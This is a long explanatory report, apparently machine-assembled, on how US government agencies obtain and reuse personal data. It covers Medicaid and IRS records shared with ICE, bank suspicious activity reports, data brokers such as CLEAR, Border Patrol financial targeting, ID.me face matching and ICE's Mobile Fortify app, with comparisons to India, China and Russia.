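The Justice Department's defence goes beyond section 1373. Federal law requires states to keep their voter lists accurate, and a state that suspects a registered voter is not a citizen has few other ways to find out. The old system could not resolve most such cases. The department also argues that SAVE disqualifies nobody, because each state decides what to do with the result, and that sharing records within the government does not injure anyone.

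In its Supreme Court brief, the department also cites fraud, arguing that without Social Security's more recent data, "malicious actors" could exploit gaps in the government's records to obtain benefits, licences or government jobs. That is a reasonable argument for using the data to check people who apply for those things, but a weaker one for searching entire voter lists.

States are partly responsible, since Texas, not DHS, cancelled the registrations. But DHS wrote the agreement that requires states to ask for proof of citizenship after any unclear answer, which predictably led to requests to citizens with outdated records.

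### Medicaid records and ICE

Citizenship data can show whether someone may vote, but immigration officers need to know where a person lives to arrest them. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, holds recent addresses for tens of millions of people. Immigrants without legal status generally cannot get full coverage, but Medicaid pays hospitals for their emergency treatment, and some states cover them with their own money.

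In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency in charge of Medicaid had given DHS records of enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington State and Washington, D.C. All four offered coverage to some immigrants who did not qualify for the federal programme. The health department said that it wanted to reserve Medicaid for people lawfully entitled to it. In July the stated purpose moved from checking eligibility to finding people. The agency agreed to let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the branch of DHS that arrests and deports people, search the records of about 79 million enrollees to identify and locate people it was looking for.

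Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco barred DHS from using their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. ICE had said since 2013 that it would not use information from health coverage applications for this purpose, and Chhabria held that the agencies had reversed their policies without a reasoned explanation. Because he objected to how they had made the decision, they remained free to make it again with better reasons.

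They did so that autumn, and on 29 December Chhabria allowed much of the sharing to go ahead from January 2026. The government relied on an immigration law that requires federal agencies to give the immigration authorities access to the identity and location of noncitizens. Chhabria agreed that this law clearly covered basic details such as addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth and immigration status. He continued to bar the sharing of medical records and of data on citizens and lawful permanent residents.

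This is the government's best legal ground in the Medicaid dispute, and it is firmer for addresses than section 1373 would be. The states mainly argued that some patients will avoid treatment if they expect a hospital form to reach ICE, and that parents without legal status may not enrol children who are citizens. Chhabria had taken that risk seriously in August, but he did not think it outweighed a statute he read as clear.

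His limits required someone to separate the permitted records from the rest before any file left the health agency. Some of the January 2026 transfers were improper, and copies of the data turned up after a deletion. Once a file is in another agency's systems, officials can fully delete it only if they know where every copy is.

### ELITE and the address score

In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described how ICE uses such addresses, based on the user guide for ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), a program Palantir built under a contract with ICE. ELITE shows possible deportation targets as points on a map. An officer can open a file on one person or draw a line around an area and select everyone inside it.

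ELITE gives an address for each person, with a "confidence score" that estimates how likely the person is to live there now. The score is based on where the address came from and how recent it is. The guide lists the health department, which oversees Medicaid, among the sources. An address that a patient gave to a clinic last month would be more useful than one from an old visa application, which helps explain why ICE wanted the health data.

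Like the scores in anti-fraud systems, this score turns records of uneven quality into a number that staff use to decide where to look first. But it rates the address, not the person's conduct, so a high score is no evidence that the person is dangerous, or even that ICE has the right person. A mistake also affects whoever lives at the address now, including citizens who have never had anything to do with Medicaid.

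The guide shows that ELITE uses health department addresses, but not how many arrests depended on them, since the tool also uses other government records and commercial data.

### Tax addresses

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was bound by a stricter confidentiality law than the health agency. Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, and the IRS had long assured them it would keep their details confidential. The law has an exception for criminal investigations, and in April 2025 the IRS and DHS signed an agreement to share data under that exception. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

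In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, blocked the IRS from sharing more taxpayer information with ICE. The exception that allows such sharing requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, so that the IRS can be sure whose record it is opening, and many of ICE's requests did not meet that requirement. In February 2026 the IRS acknowledged that it had wrongly disclosed information about thousands of people. The same month an appeals court, ruling on a different group's lawsuit, declined to block the agreement, which left its legality unsettled.

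## How do banks' fraud and identity checks reach the police?

Courts restricted what ICE could take from Medicaid and tax records, at least for a time, but ICE does not have to go to court to get the addresses that people give their banks. It can get them from *data brokers*, companies that collect personal records from many sources and sell access to them. Banks also report some customers directly to the government, as the law requires.

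### Suspicious activity reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to help the government detect money laundering, the practice of disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. Banks must verify their customers' identity, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury. Money services businesses, which cash cheques, change currency or send money abroad without being banks, have similar duties.

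A bank generally has to file a *suspicious activity report* if it has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money, is meant to evade the reporting rules, or makes no sense for that customer. The long-standing threshold is $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for most money services businesses. Both must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they are suspicious.

Suppose a café usually deposits about $2,000 in cash a week, and one week its owner deposits $9,500 on each of three days. The bank's software compares the deposits with the account's behavioural profile and alerts staff. Each deposit is just under $10,000, and deliberately splitting cash to avoid a report is itself a crime. But the owner may have sold a van and some kitchen equipment. The bank can ask where the money came from, but it must not reveal that it has filed a report.

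When a bank files a suspicious activity report, the customer is the suspect and the person best able to correct a mistake, but doesn't know about the report. With a stolen-card alert, the bank and the customer both want to stop the thief, and a text message often settles the matter.

Banks also have good reason to report when in doubt. They risk fines or criminal charges if they fail to file, and customers normally cannot sue them for filing. The Treasury received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, along with more than 20 million reports of large cash transactions.

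FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that thousands of authorised federal, state and local officials can search without a warrant. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* connects the weak legal protection of financial records to *United States v. Miller*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about bank records. Under the doctrine that grew out of that case, people have less expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others.

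A detective who searches these reports is using them for their original purpose. Congress wanted them to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, which is broad enough to cover most police work. Britain's new bank checks have a much narrower purpose, since they look only for incorrect benefit payments.

It is hard to tell how often the American reports help. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Justice Department needed better statistics on how its investigators used the reports. Even good statistics could understate their value, because a report that nobody opens this year might identify a suspect five years later. Still, such statistics would be the natural way to justify asking banks to write secret reports on millions of customers, most of whom will presumably never face a charge.

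### The 2025 border operation

The U.S. Treasury (2025) announced in December that FinCEN was examining more than 100 money services businesses near the Mexican border for violations of anti-money-laundering rules. Axios' *Treasury uses new tech targeting money lenders along Mexican border* reported that new technology let FinCEN review over a million currency transactions and 87,000 suspicious activity reports. FinCEN issued six notices of investigation, referred dozens of businesses to the tax authorities for examination, and sent more than 50 letters about compliance.

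FinCEN chose a region and a type of business, then used the records to find suspects, much as the Dutch government did with SyRI. The Treasury's reason was that such businesses near the border are more exposed to money from drug smuggling and human trafficking.

The operation stayed within the purpose of the reports, because FinCEN was checking whether businesses had obeyed the anti-laundering rules. Axios described it as part of Trump's wider border crackdown, which also targets illegal immigration, but the results the Treasury announced concern the businesses, not their customers. Those results are only the start of inquiries, so they don't show how much laundering the analysis found. The records FinCEN analysed still include customers, so someone who sends wages home through one of these shops may appear in them even if the shop is the only suspect.

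### How an address travels from a bank to ICE

The second path starts with the *credit header*, the identifying details at the top of a credit report. According to American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*, the header includes a person's name, address and Social Security number, and many companies rely on it to verify identities and prevent fraud. If someone applies for a loan under a stolen name, for example, the lender may notice that the address on the form has never appeared in the real person's header.

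404 Media's *You Opened a Credit Card. ICE Now Knows Where You Live* traced customers' details from card companies to ICE in July 2026, using government purchasing records and companies' internal documents. When a customer opens a credit card or changes address, the card company passes the address to the credit bureaus, which compile credit reports. According to Toohey's (2026) summary of the findings, *Open a credit card, and ICE learns where you live*, the bureaus Equifax and Experian feed header records into CLEAR, an investigative database. Thomson Reuters sells ICE access to CLEAR, which ICE officers can search without a warrant.

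CLEAR also feeds into ELITE, the Palantir program that shows ICE officers possible targets on a map. An internal guide shows that ELITE uses CLEAR to help rate how reliable an address is. So a detail that a bank collected to verify a customer's identity can help an officer choose a house to visit.

The address may be wrong. One Thomson Reuters employee told 404 Media that the data quality was "way worse than people expect" and described profiles that included a relative's address because of a shared bill. If a lender finds two addresses on file, it can ask the applicant another question, but ICE may send officers to the wrong home.

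Data brokers can sell police subscriptions to databases they have already built for business customers. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, like Thomson Reuters, serves both markets. The Intercept (2021) reported that LexisNexis sold data on hundreds of millions of people to banks and insurers that wanted to flag customers with a history of fraud. The company also marketed its services to police forces, and it appeared at the time to be replacing Thomson Reuters as ICE's supplier.

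In purchasing documents quoted by 404 Media, DHS defended the purchases by writing that CLEAR makes it easier to find people, assets and businesses, and that without the data it could not identify targets linked to crime, terrorism and immigration fraud "as rapidly". The claim about speed is plausible, but it leaves open whether officers should need a judge's permission.

### The fraud-prevention exception

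Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a bank must generally inform customers and let them refuse before it gives their private information to an unrelated company. But customers cannot refuse some disclosures, including reports to credit bureaus and disclosures to protect against actual or potential fraud. According to the consultancy Nestmann, companies can sell header data to prevent fraud, or to anyone with a "legal or beneficial interest relating to the consumer".

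There is a sound reason for the exception. If everyone could opt out, people who wanted to borrow under several names would be the first to do it, and lenders would lose the records they need to catch them.

A company that receives details under an exception can pass them on for any purpose the bank could have disclosed them for. A bureau can therefore supply a broker, which can supply subscribers who declare a permitted purpose. Senator Ron Wyden, who had earlier investigated Hemisphere, told 404 Media that it was "impossible for Americans to opt out".

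The word "fraud" can also be read broadly. 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’* reported that DHS planned to buy access to names, addresses, Social Security numbers, ethnicity, social media posts and location data. The stated purposes included investigating immigration fraud and what the agency called "voters fraud". Congress probably had neither in mind when it wrote the act, which is about banks. However, the act has separate provisions for law enforcement, so ICE may not need the fraud exception to justify its own searches. The exception matters mostly because it helps brokers assemble and maintain the database that ICE searches.

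Criminals have also gained access to header data, which companies share to prevent identity theft. 404 Media reported that they were selling files that appeared to come from this data for $15 in Bitcoin, or sometimes $20 with the Social Security number. Some had gained access by stealing former police officers' identities.

### The withdrawn rule on data brokers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits who may obtain a credit report and gives people the right to dispute errors in it. Brokers have long treated header data, such as names and addresses, as outside this law because it does not describe how well someone repays debts.

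In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule to change this. According to EPIC (2025), the rule would have made clear that many data brokers count as "consumer reporting agencies" and must meet the act's privacy and accuracy requirements. Brokers objected that the act did not cover them. One opponent, quoted by American Banker, argued that the bureau was trying to rewrite the law, which only Congress can do.

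The bureau withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, under an acting director appointed by Trump. It said in its official notice, CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), that it was revising its reading of the act and that the proposal no longer matched that reading or its policy objectives. It also cited comments questioning its legal authority. The bureau left open the possibility of a new proposal if it later considered one necessary.

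The rule had never taken effect, and brokers were selling header data long before 2025, so its withdrawal did not remove an existing protection, although critics of ICE's purchases present it that way. The rule might not have completely stopped ICE from getting the data, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows a consumer reporting agency to give a government body a person's name, current and former addresses, and employers. It would probably have done more to limit sales to private buyers and to give people a way to correct a wrong address.

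### What Thomson Reuters allows

With no such rule in force, the main limits on how ICE uses CLEAR are in its contract with Thomson Reuters. In a statement to 404 Media, reproduced by The Baron (2026), a website that follows Reuters, the company said it prohibits using CLEAR to find "non-criminal immigrants or undocumented individuals" for deportation "solely on the basis of the individual's immigration status". It said it enforces this restriction and that its services support investigations into child exploitation, trafficking and financial crime. According to The Week's *ICE is using a major data broker to mine for ‘fraud’*, it also said recent reporting "reflects misunderstandings" about how it governs its products.

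Much depends on the word "solely". The terms seem to allow an officer to look for someone with an old conviction or to investigate immigration fraud. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, found a broader description on an archived company page, that CLEAR was "not designed for use for mass illegal immigration inquiries". That description is no longer on the company's website. An Oregon employee whom the company dismissed told OPB of growing doubts about its assurances as ICE arrested more people without criminal histories. Those arrests do not prove that officers broke the contract, because ICE has many other sources of addresses. But outsiders cannot check, because only Thomson Reuters and ICE can see how officers use the database.

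Staff have put pressure on both suppliers. In March 2026 about 200 Thomson Reuters employees asked the company not to renew a $22.8 million ICE contract due to expire on 31 May, according to LawNext (2026), a legal technology site. That week more than 200 journalists at publications owned by RELX, which also owns LexisNexis, called for an end to LexisNexis's $22.1 million contract with DHS. After the larger purchase became public in July, more than two dozen groups asked Congress to investigate, Common Dreams reported.

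ICE had planned to pay Thomson Reuters $25 million a year for five years without competitive bidding. After the protests, it decided to invite other bidders, according to Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters*. Thomson Reuters could still win, and ICE would buy the data whichever company wins.

An earlier campaign had a similar result. After sustained public pressure, an exchange that utility companies used to share customer records promised to stop selling the data. NCLC's *Coalition Letter to CFPB* (2023), sent by consumer groups, notes that no law had required the exchange to stop, and that Thomson Reuters quickly said it would find the information elsewhere.

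### The Border Patrol's targeting teams

Header data can help officers find a person they already want. Border Patrol, the DHS force that polices the land borders, has also used financial records to decide whom to stop. In September 2026, *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) revealed that the agency has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. These teams analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass names or vehicle details to local police, who can stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime. Cox identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, Spokane on the Canadian border and Laredo on the Mexican border. The agency declined to say whether there were more.

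The teams belong to a larger programme. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, found that Border Patrol was using cameras that read licence plates to monitor millions of drivers across the country. Cox's later report added financial activity to the data the programme is known to use.

The evidence comes mainly from one case. One night in May 2026, Kyle Olson was driving across Montana, home to Wisconsin from a licensed cannabis farm in California where he works. He had cannabis products in the car. A Montana Highway Patrol sergeant pulled him over and told him the reason was that his licence plate was partly obstructed. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence. He later faced a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

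According to a DHS document that Olson received during the court case, a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team had searched "law enforcement-sensitive databases" and noticed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The agent also looked at Olson's earlier arrests, then alerted the sergeant. The sergeant confirmed in his report, quoted in *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026), that a Border Patrol analyst had told him about a vehicle with signs of possible drug trafficking.

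Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, called this parallel construction, which agents also used to conceal Hemisphere. Here, though, the sergeant did not need to obtain the financial evidence a second time. American courts generally accept a traffic stop if the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's other motives. The obstructed plate could therefore justify the stop without any test of whether the financial analysis was sound.

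Olson was carrying cannabis, which is illegal to transport across state lines, but the case is weak evidence of the method's accuracy because it came to light only through a prosecution. A driver whom police stop on a similar tip and release after finding nothing gets no court documents and probably never learns of the tip. Uncovered Investigates also notes that it is unclear how Olson's case ended.

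A spokesperson for Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, told 404 Media that Border Patrol uses "intelligence-informed analysis" to support national security operations and identify threats to public safety. The spokesperson said this work complies with the law and with privacy and oversight requirements, and that disclosing methods or data sources could endanger agents and compromise investigations. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy, cites a Military.com report that the Border Patrol teams looked for "indicators of potential smuggling and criminal activity". The agency would not say what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. In October, EPIC argued in *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that this refusal raises serious concerns about violations of people's legal rights,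 and called on lawmakers to act.

The stop may be connected to banks' fraud and laundering checks, but nobody has established that. Credit headers are an unlikely source because they contain names and addresses but no spending data. Suspicious activity reports fit the description better, since they record unusual transactions and many police agencies can search them. The agent could also have used records that investigators had subpoenaed, or money-transfer data from another agency. The vague wording of the DHS document does not settle the matter, because officials generally may not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. If one had prompted the stop, the agent would probably have written something equally vague.

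## What else are identity checks and anti-fraud apps used for once most people must use them?

The records that banks and data brokers hold go out of date as people move house, close accounts and change phone numbers, but faces change much less. Since the pandemic, American agencies have asked millions of people to photograph their faces before they can claim a benefit or open a tax account. An agency's other uses for the photo depend mainly on whether anyone keeps it and what the software compares it with.

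### One photo or a whole collection

Face-recognition software turns a photograph into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes the face, and scores how alike two templates are. Two photographs of the same person never score as identical, because the light, angle and age vary. The operator therefore sets a threshold, and the software reports a match for any score above it.

In a *one-to-one* check, the software compares a new photo with a single stored one, such as a selfie with the picture on a driving licence. A *one-to-many* search compares the new photo with every stored photo in a collection and reports anyone whose similarity score is above a set threshold. The person in the new photo does not have to give a name, or even know about the search.

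One-to-one verification and searching use the same calculation. A company can later search the templates from its one-to-one checks without collecting anything new, unless it deletes them after each check. The European Union's AI Act regulates one-to-one verification less strictly than searching, but the same stored templates can be used for either.

Searching a collection also multiplies mistakes. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, a search through *N* strangers produces *f* × *N* false matches on average. If *f* is one in a million, an impostor who holds up one stolen licence is very unlikely to pass, but a search through 10 million strangers returns about ten wrong people. The operator can raise the match threshold to exclude them, but the search will then miss more of the right people. A false match in a search can also cause trouble for somebody who was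 nowhere near the camera.

Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) list 22 risk factors in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, drawing on 37 real and invented products. One is building a biometric dataset that did not exist before. Their example is the iris scanning of refugees, which stops people from registering twice for aid but also creates a store of identifiers that a vulnerable group can never change. They suggest that a simple code might work well enough instead. The list rests on the judgment of Google staff who review such products, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

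### ID.me and the duplicate-face search

ID.me, a Virginia company, began checking unemployed Americans' identities on a large scale during the pandemic. After Congress expanded unemployment pay in 2020 and thieves claimed it in other people's names, about 30 states hired the company, which put applicants through a one-to-one check.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later estimated the fraud at between $100 billion and $135 billion. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, had put it at more than $400 billion. In a letter to Hall, the House Oversight Committee (2022) wrote that his figure far exceeded government estimates and that ID.me had not clearly explained it. The committee also noted that the company had announced a large new round of funding within months of each of Hall's public estimates.

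In February 2021 ID.me began comparing each new user's photo with its database of users to find anyone who had already opened an account under another name. It had a good reason, because a thief who puts his own photo on 50 forged licences can pass 50 one-to-one checks, and only comparing applicants with each other reveals that the photos show the same person.

CyberScoop's *Documents shed light on ID.me’s messaging to states*, based on Oregon records that the ACLU obtained, reports that ID.me called the search "Duplicate Face Detection" and never identified it in those records as facial recognition. That July, the company warned the state that one-to-many matching "introduces a higher probability of error" and complained that journalists were confusing it with one-to-one checks. Oregon's employment department understood that ID.me did not use one-to-many matching.

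On 24 January 2022 Hall publicly denied that ID.me used one-to-many recognition, calling it "more complex and problematic". Two days later the press reported leaked messages in which an ID.me engineer had raised concerns about the practice. According to Axios' *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition* (2022), Hall then admitted that the company ran such a search on selfies for government programmes that organised criminals had targeted, and he apologised.

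ID.me says the search flags fewer than 0.1% of selfies and that flagged users go to a human agent, according to Biometric Update's *US Treasury considers alternatives to ID.me biometrics for IRS online access*. By early 2022, nearly seven million people had given their biometric data to use online services at the IRS, the tax agency. If 0.1% of them were flagged, that would be about 7,000 people, including some who were not thieves.

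ID.me said it used the search only to prevent fraud. Olga Akselrod, an ACLU lawyer, answered that identity verification is itself fraud detection, so calling the search fraud prevention changes nothing. The search was close to the purpose people had submitted their pictures for, but the better objection is that users and at least one state agency did not know about it, so they had no chance to evaluate it.

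People the software could not verify had to wait for a video call. The committee's letter cites reports of waits of up to ten hours in Colorado and of applicants in Florida locked out of their accounts for up to six weeks. A study by Oregon's employment department found that young people, Spanish speakers, and Black and Native American applicants had more trouble with ID.me. The study could not establish whether face recognition was the cause, since discomfort with technology or past identity theft might also explain the pattern.

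### The tax agency's retreat and return

The IRS had planned to require ID.me for some of its online services by the summer of 2022. After objections from both parties in Congress, it dropped the plan on 7 February, and two weeks later it offered a live video interview to taxpayers who did not want to submit a selfie. It also changed its contract to require ID.me to destroy, by 11 March, the selfies and videos it held and to stop the one-to-many check when taxpayers signed in.

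These limits had gaps. ID.me could keep any biometric data it had identified as suspicious, and the committee worried that the company often flagged honest people. The evidence of deletion was a quarterly declaration from ID.me itself. The $86 million contract continued.

In January 2026 the IRS signed a new agreement with ID.me, worth up to $1 billion and running to December 2030 (Collins, 2026). ID.me claimed 156 million users at the time, and its customers included 21 federal agencies. In October, according to *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (Bracken, 2026), the Treasury began requiring ID.me for its savings-bond website, the only place where people can buy the bonds electronically.

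By then the White House budget office had told agencies to use Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, which GAO says verifies identity without biometrics. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren wrote that Americans should not have to give a company sensitive information when a secure public alternative exists. They added that older people, who hold most savings bonds, may struggle with the change. The IRS answered that taxpayers can choose either service. Critics of Login.gov include the Treasury's inspector general for tax, who raised security concerns in 2024.

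ID.me told Bracken that it had outperformed the alternatives in fighting fraud, and that it never sells or shares biometric data or matches it "against outside databases". That assurance doesn't rule out searches of ID.me's own database. ID.me also runs a shopping service. Its terms bar the use of government verification data to market that service, with some exceptions, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *ID.me terms required for IRS sign-in* (2026).

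A proposal the IRS was considering in May 2026 would undo much of the 2022 retreat. Biometric Update's *IRS proposal could turn taxpayer facial verification into long-term fraud database* explains that ID.me could keep a taxpayer's face scans while the account is open and for up to 36 months after it is deleted. The plan also appears to include one-to-many matching.

Keeping face scans longer could help the tax agency investigate fraud. Its filters flagged about 7.5 million tax returns for identity-theft checks in 2024 and 2025, and criminals can now generate faces with AI. An investigator who discovers a fraud two years late cannot compare pictures that no longer exist. Officials could see the scans only through legal process, in an investigation by law enforcement or the agency's inspector general, but law enforcement investigates much more than tax fraud. The documented searches of ID.me's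 faces were for duplicate accounts. Searching them for a suspect in an unrelated crime is so far only a possibility, but longer storage would make it more likely.

### A travellers' check on the street

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) built its Traveler Verification Service to catch people travelling on somebody else's passport. For a departing flight, the service compares a new photo of each traveller with photos of the people on the passenger list, perhaps 300 of them. American citizens could decline, and CBP promised to delete their new photos within 12 hours.

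In 2025 immigration officers began to use the same service, the Traveler Verification Service, through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a leaked email telling ICE staff to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". The officer photographs a person, and the app sends the picture to the service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingers, and the app compares the prints with the government's largest biometric collection.

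Under the rules in an internal DHS privacy analysis, ICE officers may scan anyone, regardless of citizenship, and people have no opportunity to refuse. DHS keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those that match nothing.

At a departure gate, face-scanning software has a list of who should be there, but on the street it has none. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) describes the image collections the app draws on. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that opposes the app, notes that they include photos from schemes that let members pass through airport security faster. With a false-match rate of one in a million, searching photos of 300 strangers would produce a wrong match about once in 3,300 searches, while searching 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 wrong matches every time. Real systems use far stricter thresholds, and one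 query may not reach every image, so these figures illustrate the difference in scale and do not estimate the app's error rate.

There is little evidence of actual errors, but what exists is worrying. WIRED, quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, reported in February 2026 that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. Records seen by WIRED showed that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street, and that DHS had approved it after abandoning its own privacy rules. An agent in Oregon testified, according to WIRED, that two photos of one woman had produced two different identities, at least one of which must have been wrong. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and measuring the error rate would require checking a large sample of scans against people's true identities.

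The harm from an error depends on what officers do next. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had called a match "definitive" and had said an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. If this opponent's account is accurate, a citizen whom the app misidentifies has little chance to correct the mistake on the spot. DHS told 404 Media that it would not confirm or deny its methods. The app could also spare a citizen without papers a trip to a detention centre, but only if it identifies them correctly.

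In November 2025, CBP released a version of the app for local police who enforce immigration law, which tells them either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to offer face scanning to potentially more than 1,000 agencies. It was unclear how officers would learn to use it, or how anyone could challenge a wrong match. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses Maine court records to show that ICE's files on people can also feed the screening of travellers at the border.

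In *Mission Creep*, written for the American Immigration Council, Hubbard (2026) argues that tools built for the border now monitor Americans in general. The scanning of citizens is well documented, and NPR has reported that agents approached people who were observing their operations and addressed them by name. This falls short of monitoring everybody, because an officer has to point a phone at someone. But the collections behind the app include photos of millions of people who are not suspected of anything and who provided the photos in order to travel.

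By early December 2026, the main state lawsuit against street scanning had not produced a ruling on whether the practice is lawful. Illinois and Chicago sued in January, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the capture and retention of biometric data among several allegedly unlawful policies. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not shown standing to sue, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). They have until 1 February to refile. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in February 2026 to ban the department from using face recognition inside the country.

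### Aadhaar

India has gone furthest in requiring one identity check for many purposes. In 2009 its government began creating Aadhaar, a 12-digit number tied to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph, and more than 1.3 billion people now have one. The government wanted to stop leakage from welfare. In 2005 the Planning Commission estimated that about 58% of subsidised grain never reached the poor families it was for. Some went to invented or duplicate households, which an identity check can expose. Shopkeepers also sold some illegally, which a check does less to prevent.

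Aadhaar uses both kinds of matching. When someone enrols, the system searches all the stored biometrics to check that the person does not already have a number. When they collect rations, it compares their fingerprint with the one stored under their number. The search at enrolment is the reason for keeping everyone's biometrics in one place.

Officials soon required the Aadhaar number for more than rations, including tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones. In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare and income tax by four votes to one. It struck down the requirements for bank accounts and phones, stopped private companies from demanding the number under the Aadhaar Act, and cut the time for keeping records of each identity check from five years to six months.

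Parliament and the government then allowed some of the uses the court had barred. A 2019 law let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agreed. A 2021 law allowed election officials to ask voters for their Aadhaar numbers, and rules from January 2025 let private bodies apply to use the system for purposes such as making services easier to access. All three describe the use as voluntary, but customers may have little choice in practice if the alternative is slower or a clerk does not offer it.

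This widening of uses is documented, but it is different from surveillance. The records of checks could show which organisations a person has dealt with and when. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting in 2018, considered the risk of profiling serious, while the majority thought the design and the law limited that risk enough. Police access has met resistance. When investigators of a rape in Goa wanted Aadhaar biometrics, the agency that runs the system went to the Supreme Court, which blocked the transfer in 2014. The Aadhaar Act now bars the agency from sharing fingerprints and iris scans for anything except issuing numbers and checking identity.

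### Anti-fraud measures on the phone

An app can collect more data than an identity check does because it stays on the phone between checks. China's National Anti-Fraud Centre app, which the Ministry of Public Security released in March 2021, warns users about suspicious calls, messages and software. Officials put losses from phone and online fraud at about 35 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion) in 2020. Installation was officially voluntary, but many local authorities and employers insisted on it.

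The Financial Times reported that the app was on more than 200 million phones by that September. The newspaper also spoke to people whom police had questioned after they looked at foreign financial news sites. One man in Shanghai said that officers had asked whether he had contacts abroad. These are only a few personal accounts, but they agree with one another and are good evidence that the questioning took place. They are weaker evidence that the app prompted it, because Chinese authorities can also monitor network traffic. Fraudsters use fake foreign investment sites, so a visit to one could be a genuine reason to warn somebody, but it would not explain questions about contacts abroad.

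India tried to make an app compulsory in November 2025. Its telecoms department ordered manufacturers to install Sanchar Saathi on every new phone within 90 days and to make sure that nobody disabled its functions. The app lets people block a stolen phone by its IMEI number, report scam calls and see which phone lines are registered in their name. The home ministry had put losses to online fraud in 2024 at about 228 billion rupees ($2.7 billion), three times the previous year's total.

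Opposition politicians and digital-rights groups objected that the app could ask for access to call logs, messages and the camera. The telecoms minister replied that users could delete it, although the order appeared to rule that out. The government withdrew the requirement on 3 December, within days of the order becoming public, and said enough people were choosing the app voluntarily. Critics had shown what the app's permissions might allow, but not that officials had used it to spy on anyone.

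In August 2025 Russia's communications regulator limited calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, which it described as the main services that criminals used to deceive people and extort money. The central bank had reported that thieves took 27.5 billion roubles (about $300 million) from bank customers in 2024. WhatsApp said the real reason for the limits was that its service was secure and encrypted.

From September 2025, phones sold in Russia had to come with Max, a messaging service from VK, a technology company with close ties to the state. Russian law already requires messaging services to store users' messages and give them to the security services on demand. Max's operator can comply because the service does not encrypt conversations end to end, whereas WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages. How often officials obtain messages this way is not publicly known. Preventing fraud can justify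 limits on calls from strangers, but it does not explain why everyone needs one particular replacement app.

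## How well do these systems work, against fraud and against other targets?

Governments defended most of the systems described so far by citing the cost of fraud, and the US Treasury has published enough about one system, Do Not Pay, to examine that defence. Federal agencies and state-run programmes use this free service to check the people and firms they are about to pay. It looks for payees who have died, ineligible firms and invalid bank accounts. Miskell (2026), testifying to Congress for the Treasury, blamed "complex legal and administrative barriers" for its limited use. Only 4% of federal programmes had completed the steps for full access in fiscal 2024.

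### What the screening has stopped

By the end of September 2026, 99% of federal programs had access to Do Not Pay, according to the Treasury's fiscal-year results in Newsroom America's *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The Treasury screened 2.3 billion records that year, nearly four times as many as the year before, and verified about 1.1 billion payments worth $3.7 trillion. It returned about 13,500 payments, worth $175 million, that would have gone to dead people.

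Most of these figures describe activity. A programme with access may seldom use it, and the $3.7 trillion is the value of everything the Treasury checked. Only the $175 million measures money stopped, about $1 in every $21,000 checked. It covers only dead payees, so it leaves out whatever agencies saved by consulting Do Not Pay earlier, when deciding whom to pay.

The Treasury's results also include no count of payments wrongly stopped, such as a pension for someone whom a clerk had mistakenly recorded as dead. At this stage, even if all 13,500 returns had been errors, the check would have wrongly stopped only one payment in 81,000. But such a pensioner may wait weeks for money.

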